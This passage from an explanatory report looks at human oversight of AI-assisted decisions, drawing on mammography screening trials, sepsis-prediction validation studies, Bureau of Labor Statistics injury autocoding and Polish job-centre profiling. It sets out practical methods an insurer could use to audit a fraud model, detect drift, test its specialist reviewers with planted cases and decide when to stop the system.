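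The scores separated the scans well. Among roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found 208 cancers in the 2,875 scans that scored 10 (one in 14), 30 in the 6,351 that scored 8 or 9, and six in the 30,464 that scored 7 or less (about one in 5,000).

They also often disagreed with the system. It flagged 490 scans as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to call these women back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 189, of whom 136 had cancer, and so went against the system in 61% of cases. The symptoms women reported also mattered, though a score based on images doesn't take them into account. Among women who scored 1 to 9 and were called back, about a quarter had reported symptoms such as a lump.

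### The cancers that screening missed

A trial like this can look successful too early, because if a single reader overlooks a cancer, nobody knows until the woman falls ill or has her next scan. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors find after a scan judged normal, either before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

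*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening in the full trial of 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then reported the trial's interval cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
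|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defines success for AI-supported reading as at most a 20% increase in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. This is good evidence that giving most scans a single reader, with the AI's help, did not cause a large rise in missed cancers, but it doesn't establish that missed cancers fell.

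The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, yet the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the drop in interval cancers should have been much closer to 76. A later screening would probably have found some of them. Others might never have harmed the woman, which would make them cases of overdiagnosis. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. Chance may also have put more women with cancer in the AI group.

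The AI group differed from the other group in the number of readers, the visible scores and the marks on the image, so the trial can't show which of these helped. The conditions were also unusually good. One unit in Malmö read all the scans, with one make of scanner and one AI system, and 12 of its 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 scans a year. The researchers collected no data on ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the scores worked less well for some ethnic groups of women.

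Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely on the AI too much over time. A software update can also change which women are sent to a second reader, even if the hospital keeps its rule of two readers for a score of 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial model on past scans. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%.

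### Normal tags and late alerts in Germany

In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists read each scan independently, and the scan goes to a consensus conference if either of them finds it suspicious. The PRAIM study kept both radiologists and added an AI system with two thresholds. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analyses the study's data on 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites.

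The system tagged the least suspicious 57% of scans as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and selected the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". A radiologist first read each safety-net scan without any marks. If they judged it unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspect area marked, and they had to either change their decision or reject the alert. The remaining scans got neither a tag nor an alert.

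The safety net is a judge-first design, and experiments with such designs have had mixed results. It improves on most of them by interrupting only when the radiologist and the AI clearly disagree, and by pointing to a place in the image that the radiologist can examine. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 women being called back and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues state that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but each scan had two readers, so the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

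It will take two to three years of follow-up to learn whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the roughly 155,000 scans in the AI group that the system had tagged as normal. They read these scans faster, taking a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for scans that had neither a tag nor an alert. Faster reading saves time on healthy women but leaves less chance of spotting a cancer that the AI has missed.

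After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. They called back about the same share of women in both groups. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, the type that raises the most concern about overdiagnosis. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

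The adjustment matters a great deal because the study wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read all the tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They had practical reasons, such as the AI viewer's lack of synchronised zoom until an update during the study. As a result, the AI group got more than its share of easy scans, and a simple comparison would have been biased against the AI.

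Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan. They gave more weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the pair of radiologists and the AI's tag. Before this adjustment, detection was only about 8% higher in the AI group, and radiologists called back more women there (44.5 per 1,000, compared with 38.4). The method is sensible, and the researchers tested it by looking for an effect where there should have been none. They found a difference of 0.8%, but the margin of error ran from about −10% to +12%, so the test could have missed a moderate bias. At least one of the study's authors also works for Vara, which sells the system. For these reasons, MASAI is the stronger evidence.

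If nobody in the German study had read the scans tagged as normal, the number of readings would have fallen by 57% and the number of women called back by 15%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, but the 20 cancers that radiologists found in tagged scans would have been missed. These figures are calculated from the study's data, and none of its hospitals tried this on patients.

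In a third study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists didn't see the AI's results while reading scans. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how scans above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This arrangement did better than ordinary double reading. Detection therefore rose whether radiologists saw the AI's results during the reading, after a first judgement or only at the conference. No trial has compared these designs directly, but the pattern suggests that the accuracy of the scores mattered more than when radiologists saw them.

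### CoDoC's test on old scans

The Swedish and German systems used thresholds people set in advance. CoDoC, which Google researchers and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2023, learns from past cases when to pass a scan to a clinician. An earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), explains the method in detail.

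CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the diagnostic AI's score, the clinicians' conclusion and the true outcome, such as a biopsy result. It uses these to estimate, for each possible score, whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right. If radiologists did better than the AI on past scans with scores between 0.3 and 0.6, for example, CoDoC would send new scans in that range to radiologists and let the AI decide the rest. It doesn't use the diagnostic model's internal workings, so a hospital can add it to a system that nobody there can explain or modify.

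The researchers tested this on mammograms from 25,856 women, taken at two English screening centres between 2012 and 2015. Compared with the centres' original double reading, CoDoC would have found about the same share of cancers with a third of the readings, 0.7 per woman instead of 2.1. It would also have raised fewer false alarms. The paper reports 25% fewer, but its specificities, 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC, imply about a fifth fewer.

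CoDoC was less successful in a test on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, which covered five commercial systems that decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis. It improved three of them but not the two most accurate. To find out why, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the same cases they would use to judge it. Even then it could hardly improve on those two systems, because the radiologists were not clearly better than the AI at any score. Under the formula for a review's value, no cases would then be sent for review. An insurer could run the same check on old claims before paying specialists to review new ones, provided it had the specialists' independent judgements of the old claims and knew the true outcomes.

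These were retrospective tests, not trials. The researchers combined stored scores with opinions that radiologists had given years earlier, so no radiologist received a scan from CoDoC. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the setting as "hypothetical". In a live clinic, radiologists would know that the AI had passed the case on and would spend the day reading difficult scans, and either of these might change how well they read. Old records also leave some outcomes uncertain. When the AI flagged a scan that the radiologists had cleared, the researchers could learn of a cancer only if doctors diagnosed it later, because the woman had no biopsy at the time.

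### Coding injury reports

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used a confidence threshold for more than a decade. Each year it collects about 300,000 short descriptions of workplace injuries and assigns each one codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the body part affected, the event and its sources. A typical report describes a nurse who strained their lower back trying to catch a patient who slipped.

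Staff assigned every code by hand until the 2014 survey. Since then, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a model has estimated the best code for each item, and the Bureau has accepted it if the model's confidence exceeds a "predetermined threshold". The Bureau's description of the method doesn't give the number, but its slides explain how to find it. Analysts try different thresholds, using the machine's codes above each one and human codes below it. They compare each combined result with a gold standard and look for the threshold that produces the best overall quality. The comparison takes into account human mistakes as well as the machine's.

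The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* gives the share that the machine assigned for four of the six kinds of code.

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature of injury | Part of body | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2017 | 77% | 70% | 68% | 46% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
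| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 81% |

Both falls have a likely explanation. In 2020, the Bureau sent every report that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to its staff, because the model had not been trained on such cases. This was wiser than relying on the model's ordinary confidence scores, which are a poor guide to whether a case is unfamiliar. Once the training data included covid cases, the model began coding them. In 2023, the Bureau adopted a new version of its injury classification. The share coded by machine fell for all the injury codes but rose for occupation, which uses a separate classification.

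The evidence on accuracy is favourable but comes from the Bureau itself. Alexander Measure, who worked on the system, told Nextgov for *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019) that even the first models were more accurate than trained staff, and that the neural networks that replaced them made significantly fewer errors. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes the earlier models more cautiously, as near or better than human accuracy but still prone to "plenty of errors".

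The human standard wasn't high. When the Bureau asked its regional experts to code 1,000 reports independently, pairs of experts agreed on average only 70.4% of the time. Neither a better model nor a human reviewer can resolve some of the disagreement, because some reports have no single right answer. For example, one report gives the job title as "firefighter/paramedic", but the classification has a separate code for each job.

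The Bureau also introduced the system cautiously. At first it used the model only to review codes, according to later Bureau of Labor Statistics slides, and it expanded automatic coding over several years. It advises others to move slowly and to hold back a sample of cases for continual checking. Its task was easier than an insurer's in one respect, because a wrong code slightly distorts a statistic but doesn't deny anyone a benefit, so injured workers don't need to know why the model chose a particular code.

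### Why screening suits this approach better than benefits or hiring

Independent field results are hard to find for insurance claims, customer service and document processing, although companies in all three route cases by score. Vendors' figures for the share of cases automated are no substitute, because they don't show how many of the automated decisions were wrong. Whether the screening results apply to these fields depends on whether the same conditions hold.

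Researchers can usually find out whether a cancer screening result was right. A biopsy shows whether a woman who was called back has cancer, and many of the cancers that screening missed appear within a few years, so the Swedish researchers could look for them in a cancer registry. Honest insurance claims that were wrongly refused are harder to find because no registry lists them.

Screening programmes also handle very large numbers of similar cases. MASAI needed 100,000 women to have a good chance of showing that interval cancers had not risen by more than a fifth. The people who read the scans have years of training, read thousands of scans a year and learn from biopsies which of their suspicions were right.

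A benefits office handles many cases but often doesn't find out whether its decisions were right. It learns about wrongful refusals mainly through appeals, and many people who were wrongly refused may never appeal. It finds wrongful payments mainly where it chooses to investigate, so if it investigates people with poor scores, those scores can seem accurate even when they aren't, as the worthless labels did to the physicians in the drug experiments. Caseworkers may know the rules well, but without reliable outcomes they can't learn which of their judgements were mistaken. Records discussed later show how badly human review can fail in public services.

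Recruiters are worse placed to set a threshold, because an employer may receive thousands of applications but learns only how the people it hires perform. A firm that hires 30 people a year would need decades to collect enough outcomes, and by then both the jobs and the model would have changed. Even highly experienced recruiters may have no agreed right answer against which to measure their skill.

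Another advantage of screening is that a high score only leads to more tests. The woman doesn't need to know why the AI scored her scan a 10, because the biopsy provides much better evidence than any explanation of the model could. A benefits office could likewise use a high score only to start an inquiry, and keep paying until a caseworker finds something. The insurer could treat the 91% on the water-damage claim as a reason to inspect the flat. If the inspector found that the pipe had never burst, the policyholder could respond to that specific finding, and if it had, the insurer would pay.

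## Testing the system and its reviewers after launch

An insurer that can't examine its fraud model's reasoning can still test the model's results. It needs to check how often the model is right, whether the same claim gets the same score twice, whether errors affect some customers more than others, and whether any of this has changed since launch. It also needs to check how many of the model's errors its specialists catch, because a reviewer who never catches any only adds cost. Supervisors ask for many of these tests but seldom describe how to run them.

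### A sepsis model that hospitals tested late

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) checked the model's scores against the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.63. This means that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a 63% chance of having a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ones would give 1.

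*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model, at the usual alert threshold, caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and 12% of its alerts were right. Epic disputed the 2021 study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objects that Epic identified sepsis from imprecise billing codes. A vendor's accuracy figure can therefore be correct without measuring what the buyer needs to know.

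Later studies supported the critics. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three of them and found an AUC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly repeated what they knew.

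Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The hospitals kept the old version running in the background after they switched, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

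The four sites still needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to set its threshold at 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, and another at 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with the right local threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before the hospital had the blood count that the model needs. At the University of Michigan, such cases made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

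According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. They had not switched even though the study had reported the original's poor test results four years earlier.

The new version's measured performance also depends on whether researchers evaluate it per hospital stay or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers used one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

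The first method makes the model look better than it is because, for patients who develop sepsis, it takes the highest score from the eight hours beforehand and ignores any earlier false alarms. Doctors receive alerts one at a time, so the second method is closer to their experience. Local tuning would probably have improved both results, but Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without it. An insurer faces a similar choice if its fraud model rescores a claim whenever a new document arrives. It should test the score that staff act on, rather than the highest or last score for each claim.

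### When the model influences its own test results

Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt a doctor to order these, so a patient may be counted as a sepsis case partly because of the alert. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, but note that recorded sepsis rates didn't change when the new version arrived. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem because their hospitals ran the model without showing clinicians the scores.

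The insurer has a worse version of this problem. If it records every refused claim as fraud, refusing the water-damage claim will count as proof that the 91% was right, and the next version of the model will be trained on that record. The insurer should instead record how it established each outcome. A forged invoice that the supposed issuer disowns is good evidence of fraud. If the only evidence is that the policyholder stopped answering letters, the insurer should leave the claim out of accuracy tests. Before launching a new model, the insurer can also run it for a few months without showing anyone its scores, so that they can't affect the outcomes.

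### Testing accuracy and comparing groups

With reliable outcomes, the accuracy test itself is simple:

1. Choose closed claims that the model didn't train on and whose outcomes someone established without relying on its score.
2. Run them through the live system, using the version and the data feeds that staff use.
3. Count the honest claims it flagged and the fraudulent claims it cleared separately, since these errors harm different people.
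4. Check calibration, then repeat the whole test on newer claims at regular intervals.

The insurer makes the same counts for each group, because an overall score can hide large differences. In the Boston study, the AUC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.86 for all patients. But at the threshold the researchers used, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases among patients under 34 and 67% among those over 69. It also raised false alarms for about a third of the older patients without sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones. Only 54 of the younger patients developed sepsis, so the 35% is a rough estimate, but the gap is too large to ignore.

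Some of the gap arises because sepsis is much rarer in young people. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) notes that there are several definitions of fairness and no system can satisfy them all at once. The insurer therefore has to decide before the test which errors should be equally common across groups. For a fraud model, the share of honest customers flagged is a sensible choice, because they are the people harmed by a false accusation.

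Small groups need samples of their own. If a group makes up a tenth of customers, a random sample of 300 claims will include about 30 from that group. Even if the insurer finds no errors among those 30, the group's true error rate could be as high as 9.5%.

### Testing stability

The simplest stability test is to run the same claim more than once. The insurer might take 200 closed claims, run each one ten times and count how many score above the review threshold on some runs and below it on others. A conventional classifier should give identical scores every time, so any difference points to a fault in the software or the data feed. A language model's scores often vary between runs, and if a claim scores 91% on one run and 60% on the next, whether the policyholder gets paid depends partly on chance.

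In a second test, the insurer makes small changes to the claim, one at a time, and checks whether the fraud score changes. The score should stay the same if the documents are in a different order, the date is in another format or the policyholder's name is replaced with one more common in another ethnic group. It should rise if a tester swaps the plumber's report for one that found no leak. If it doesn't, the model may be ignoring the report.

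These tests don't require known outcomes, so the insurer can run them every night. They can also show something about what drives a score without anyone looking inside the model. But a model can pass them all and still be consistently wrong. The name test can also miss a model whose scores depend on postcodes rather than names.

The insurer should repeat both its accuracy and stability tests whenever the vendor updates the system. Suppose the old and new versions each get 950 of 1,000 test claims right. The new one may have corrected 30 of the old errors and introduced 30 others. Accuracy is the same, but specialists who have learned where the old version tends to fail will now look for errors in the wrong places. The insurer should run both versions on the same claims and read those where the results differ. It can only do this if its contract requires the vendor to announce updates and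 keep the old version available for a while.

### Detecting drift before the outcomes arrive

The insurer can look for drift in incoming claims, the model's scores or its accuracy. The first two are quick to measure. The insurer first records what is normal, for example that the model flags 4% of claims, or 400 out of 10,000 a month. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 20 in either direction, so the insurer could investigate any month with fewer than 340 or more than 460 flagged claims. If the model flags 520 claims in a wet November, someone needs to find out whether fraud has increased or the model is wrongly flagging claims for burst pipes.

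It can do the same for each input, such as the share of claims from new policies. But if it tracks 40 inputs and sets each limit so that random variation alone would breach it in 5% of months, it will get about two false alarms a month, and staff may stop reading them. It is more useful to set limits only on the few inputs that matter most, and to make those limits harder to breach by chance.

Some drift can't be detected from the inputs. If fraudsters learn which invoices get through, their claims will look more and more like honest ones, and only the outcomes will show that the model is missing them. But a disputed claim can take two years to get through the courts, by which time the insurer may have replaced the model. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes true outcomes as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable"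 after launch. An insurer that doesn't want to wait has to pay for thorough investigations of a sample of recent claims.

### Sampling the claims that nobody reviews

That sample has to include randomly chosen claims that went through without review, because the insurer can learn little about them from complaints or the specialists' own caseload.

Suppose the insurer checks 300 of the 8,000 claims that the system handled alone in a month and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1%, or about 80 wrong decisions that month. At that rate, a random sample of 300 claims would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a sample with no errors is 3 divided by the sample size.

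If the insurer finds six errors instead, its best estimate of the error rate is 2%, or 160 wrong decisions, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 340. A system with a 5% error rate would produce about 15 errors in such a sample, so the insurer could probably tell a 2% error rate from a 5% one.

Auditors also make mistakes. If a specialist is wrong in 5% of cases, an audit of 300 claims that the system handled perfectly would turn up about 15 apparent errors. To address this, the insurer can have specialists judge the 300 claims without seeing the system's answer, then investigate only the disagreements. At €12 per review, the first stage costs €3,600. If the system's true error rate is 2%, there will be about 20 disagreements, and investigating them thoroughly at €200 each adds €4,000. The insurer will still miss the occasional case where the specialist and the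 system make the same mistake.

It can also sample risky claims more heavily, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose it checks 150 of the 1,000 claims just above the threshold and finds nine errors, then checks 150 of the other 7,000 and finds one. Scaled up, that is 60 errors in the first group and about 47 in the second, for an overall error rate of 1.3%. Without the correction, ten errors in 300 claims would give a rate of 3.3%.

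Random sampling usually misses rare faults. If a fault affects one claim in 10,000, a monthly sample of 300 claims has about a 3% chance of including an example, and a year of these samples has about a 30% chance. To find such faults, the insurer has to test the system on invented difficult claims, but this only works for faults that someone has thought of.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

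The specialists need testing as much as the model does. The insurer can plant cases with known errors and count how many the specialists catch. The override rate can't show this because the insurer doesn't know how many errors ordinary cases contain.

For decades, airports have tested security officers with X-ray machines that insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags, a technique called threat image projection. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to suggestions from before 1964 for testing radar operators and factory inspectors. The machines typically add an image to between 1% and 4% of bags. Officers know they are being tested but not when. When an officer suspects a threat and presses a button, the machine immediately shows whether it was an inserted image. In the EU, officers whose scores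 are too low must do more training.

The images also help keep officers alert. Real bombs are extremely rare, and people are more likely to miss things they hardly ever see. Specialists who review a model that is right 95% of the time face a similar problem, because they seldom see an error.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 officers at a European airport took over four years. It compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who caught more of the projected images also caught more of the real items, so the scores are useful. But officers found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones, so the scores overstated how well they detected real threats. Similarly, a specialist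 who catches 90% of the errors an insurer plants may catch a smaller share of real ones.

Scoring individual officers also takes a lot of data. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. To reach a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression, the airport needed 93 tests per officer in the first six months but 189 in the last six. Average scores had risen above 90% by then, which made it harder to tell good officers from very good ones. If a score has consequences for someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8. In the last six months, that would have taken 324 tests per officer, and 82% of officers had taken fewer.

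An insurer's numbers will be much smaller. If a specialist catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 88%, so the specialist could be excellent or could be missing half the errors. With 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 79%. If the insurer plants errors in 3% of the 2,000 claims its specialists review each month, the resulting 60 errors are enough for a fair estimate of the team's catch rate. But each of ten specialists would see only six a month and take nearly a year and a half to reach 100. Until then, the insurer should use the results to judge its review process rather than individual specialists.

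The results can also be used to estimate the chance that a specialist copies the AI's answer, which is used in the formula for setting the review threshold. A specialist misses a planted error either by copying the AI or by judging independently and getting it wrong. If the specialist misses 30% of planted errors and is wrong in 5% of similar claims without AI, the chance of copying is (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 26%. With only 20 planted errors, the true chance could be anywhere from 7% to 52%.

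To plant a case, the insurer can proceed as follows:

1. Take a closed claim that the model got wrong and whose true outcome is certain. Errors found in the random audits are ideal because they are the kind the model really makes.
2. Change the names, dates and reference numbers, and make sure the claim can't trigger a real payment or letter.
3. Put it in a specialist's queue at a random time, with the model's wrong score attached.
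4. Record the decision and the time taken, then tell the specialist the answer.
5. Plant some claims that the model got right as well. Otherwise a specialist who rejects every score will get full marks.

The airport couldn't fully take that last step because its system didn't record false alarms in a usable form. It can also be hard to make planted cases realistic. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which officers thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could make the technique less effective. Specialists would spot a planted claim just as easily if its telephone number didn't work. The insurer also has to retire planted cases before specialists start to recognise them.

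Feedback can also mislead reviewers. An officer who presses the button and learns that the machine inserted nothing may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. The insurer can avoid this by giving feedback only after the specialist has closed the claim. It should also copy the covert tests by occasionally having someone submit an invented claim through the website, which tests the model, the threshold and the specialist together.

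Langer and colleagues contrast these tests with checklists, the usual way to check whether a company complies with a rule. An auditor can easily confirm that overseers have had training on automation bias and that the system has a stop button, but that doesn't show that anyone would notice a failure and press it. Tests of whether overseers catch errors would, but Langer and colleagues worry that they take a lot of money and expertise, that results from one workplace may not apply in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat them. They suggest combining the two, with tests where a checklist leaves doubts. Planted cases weaken the objection about cost, since specialists take the test during their normal work. The insurer could plant a few cases all the time and more after an update or a change of staff.

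### What official guidance says about monitoring

None of the official documents gives an organisation a complete method. The NIST report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and its main finding is that trusted standards for monitoring AI after launch don't yet exist. Workshop participants wanted limits that would trigger a review when performance strays too far from a baseline, but some were unsure what to do after an alert. Participants also had trouble keeping up with vendors' releases. Problems with how people use and respond to AI came up more often in the workshops than the literature, and Rao and colleagues think this area of monitoring may be underexplored.

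The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consulted the public from 30 September to 1 December 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use. Its questions included what should trigger a reassessment, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency's 2026 plans included new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance, which Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes as yet to come.

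Knobbe Martens' *How to Measure Performance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* mentions FDA guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out which changes it intends to make to a device and how it will test them. An insurer could ask its vendor for a similar plan.

*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Much of this data has to come from the organisations that use the system, which must monitor it and pass on relevant information under *Article 26*. A financial institution meets the Article 26 monitoring duty if it follows the governance rules in EU financial services law, so a bank's existing controls may be enough.

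Article 72 has applied since August 2026, but most of the high-risk rules it refers to start only in December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which could leave providers of stand-alone systems three months to use it. The article covers the system's performance and its compliance with the Act, including the design requirements for human oversight. Like Article 14, it doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

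### Deciding when to stop the system

Tests protect customers only if a bad result leads to a change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose several safeguards for models with limited explainability, including circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. The insurer has to decide beforehand what will trip the breaker, how to handle claims while the system is off and who may switch it back on.

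Suppose the insurer spreads its 300 audits over four weeks, 75 a week, and stops automatic decisions if a week's audits find six or more errors. With a true error rate of 2%, chance alone would cause a stop about once in five years. If the error rate jumped to 10%, there would be a 77% chance of a stop in the first week. If it rose to 5%, a stop would take about six weeks on average, and the system would make more than 500 wrong decisions in that time. A second limit on the four-week total would help catch smaller rises. The insurer can also use triggers that don't depend on audits, such as the specialists' performance.

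| Trigger | What the insurer does meanwhile | What it needs before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more errors in a week's audit | Pays small claims after simple rule checks and sends large ones to specialists | Good results on new claims like those that failed |
| The vendor changes the model without notice | Goes back to the previous version | A comparison of both versions on the same claims |
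| Flagged claims rise far above the normal range | Keeps the model's scores from delaying any payment | An explanation for the rise, or a clean audit of flagged claims |
| Specialists catch fewer than half of a month's planted errors | Hides scores until specialists have made their own judgement, and adds a second reader for refusals | A better catch rate on new planted errors |

The fallback is the hardest part to get right. If the insurer sent all 8,000 automated claims a month to specialists who can handle 2,000, each month the system was stopped would create four months of extra work, and honest customers would wait for their money. A manager who knows this will hesitate to stop the system. Hospitals have had the same difficulty. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care and couldn't turn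 them off. An insurer should therefore rehearse its fallback for a day or two each year while the model is working well.

The team whose targets depend on automation shouldn't decide whether to restart the system. That decision could go to the head of risk, who would need to see the test results and sign a record of the reasons. If the model is interpretable, the head of risk could ask what went wrong and check that the developers had fixed it. The developers of an opaque model may only be able to report that they retrained it and the errors went away, so the head of risk has to rely on further tests. It would then be wise to let the system handle a few hundred claims a week, with a specialist checking every one, before it goes back to 8,000 a month.

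## Records of how human reviewers behave in practice

Clerks in Polish job centres could change the category that a computer assigned to each unemployed person, but early figures show they did so in just under one case in 100. Records like these show how people review a system's outputs when they have a full caseload and a manager to answer to, conditions that experiments can rarely reproduce. But the records seldom show which outputs were wrong, so it is hard to tell good reviewers from bad ones.

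### Job centres in Poland

Poland introduced the system in 2014, when its job centres couldn't afford to help everyone. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, it scored each person on 24 items, including age, disability and length of unemployment, and used the total to put them in one of three groups. About two-thirds went into the second group, whose members could apply for many kinds of help. Around 30% went into the third, for people with serious difficulties such as addiction or chronic illness, and job centres offered them little.

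The government originally intended the computer's category as advice, which clerks could accept or refuse. Most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, so accepting the category was safer for them.

In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the system useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. (GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports the 44% as a share of staff instead.) Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that the policy itself and working conditions both helped explain why clerks who were critical of the algorithm so rarely overrode it. They also found that some clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it.

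During the interview that produced the score, clerks could change a person's category without leaving an override in the records. They had to match each person's answers to fixed lists, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work, and picking a different option could change the category. The figure of one in 100 may therefore understate how often clerks used their own judgement. But hidden corrections help only people whose clerk is willing to make them, and the ministry can't use them to find out what is wrong with the system.

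Many job centres treated the computer's category as final, while others treated it as one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same algorithm, argues that earlier research concentrated too much on reviewers' cognitive limitations. It identifies policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology as influences on how clerks oversaw the system. If that is right, training clerks to recognise automation bias would not have been enough, because a clerk can know that a category is wrong and still have good reasons not to change it.

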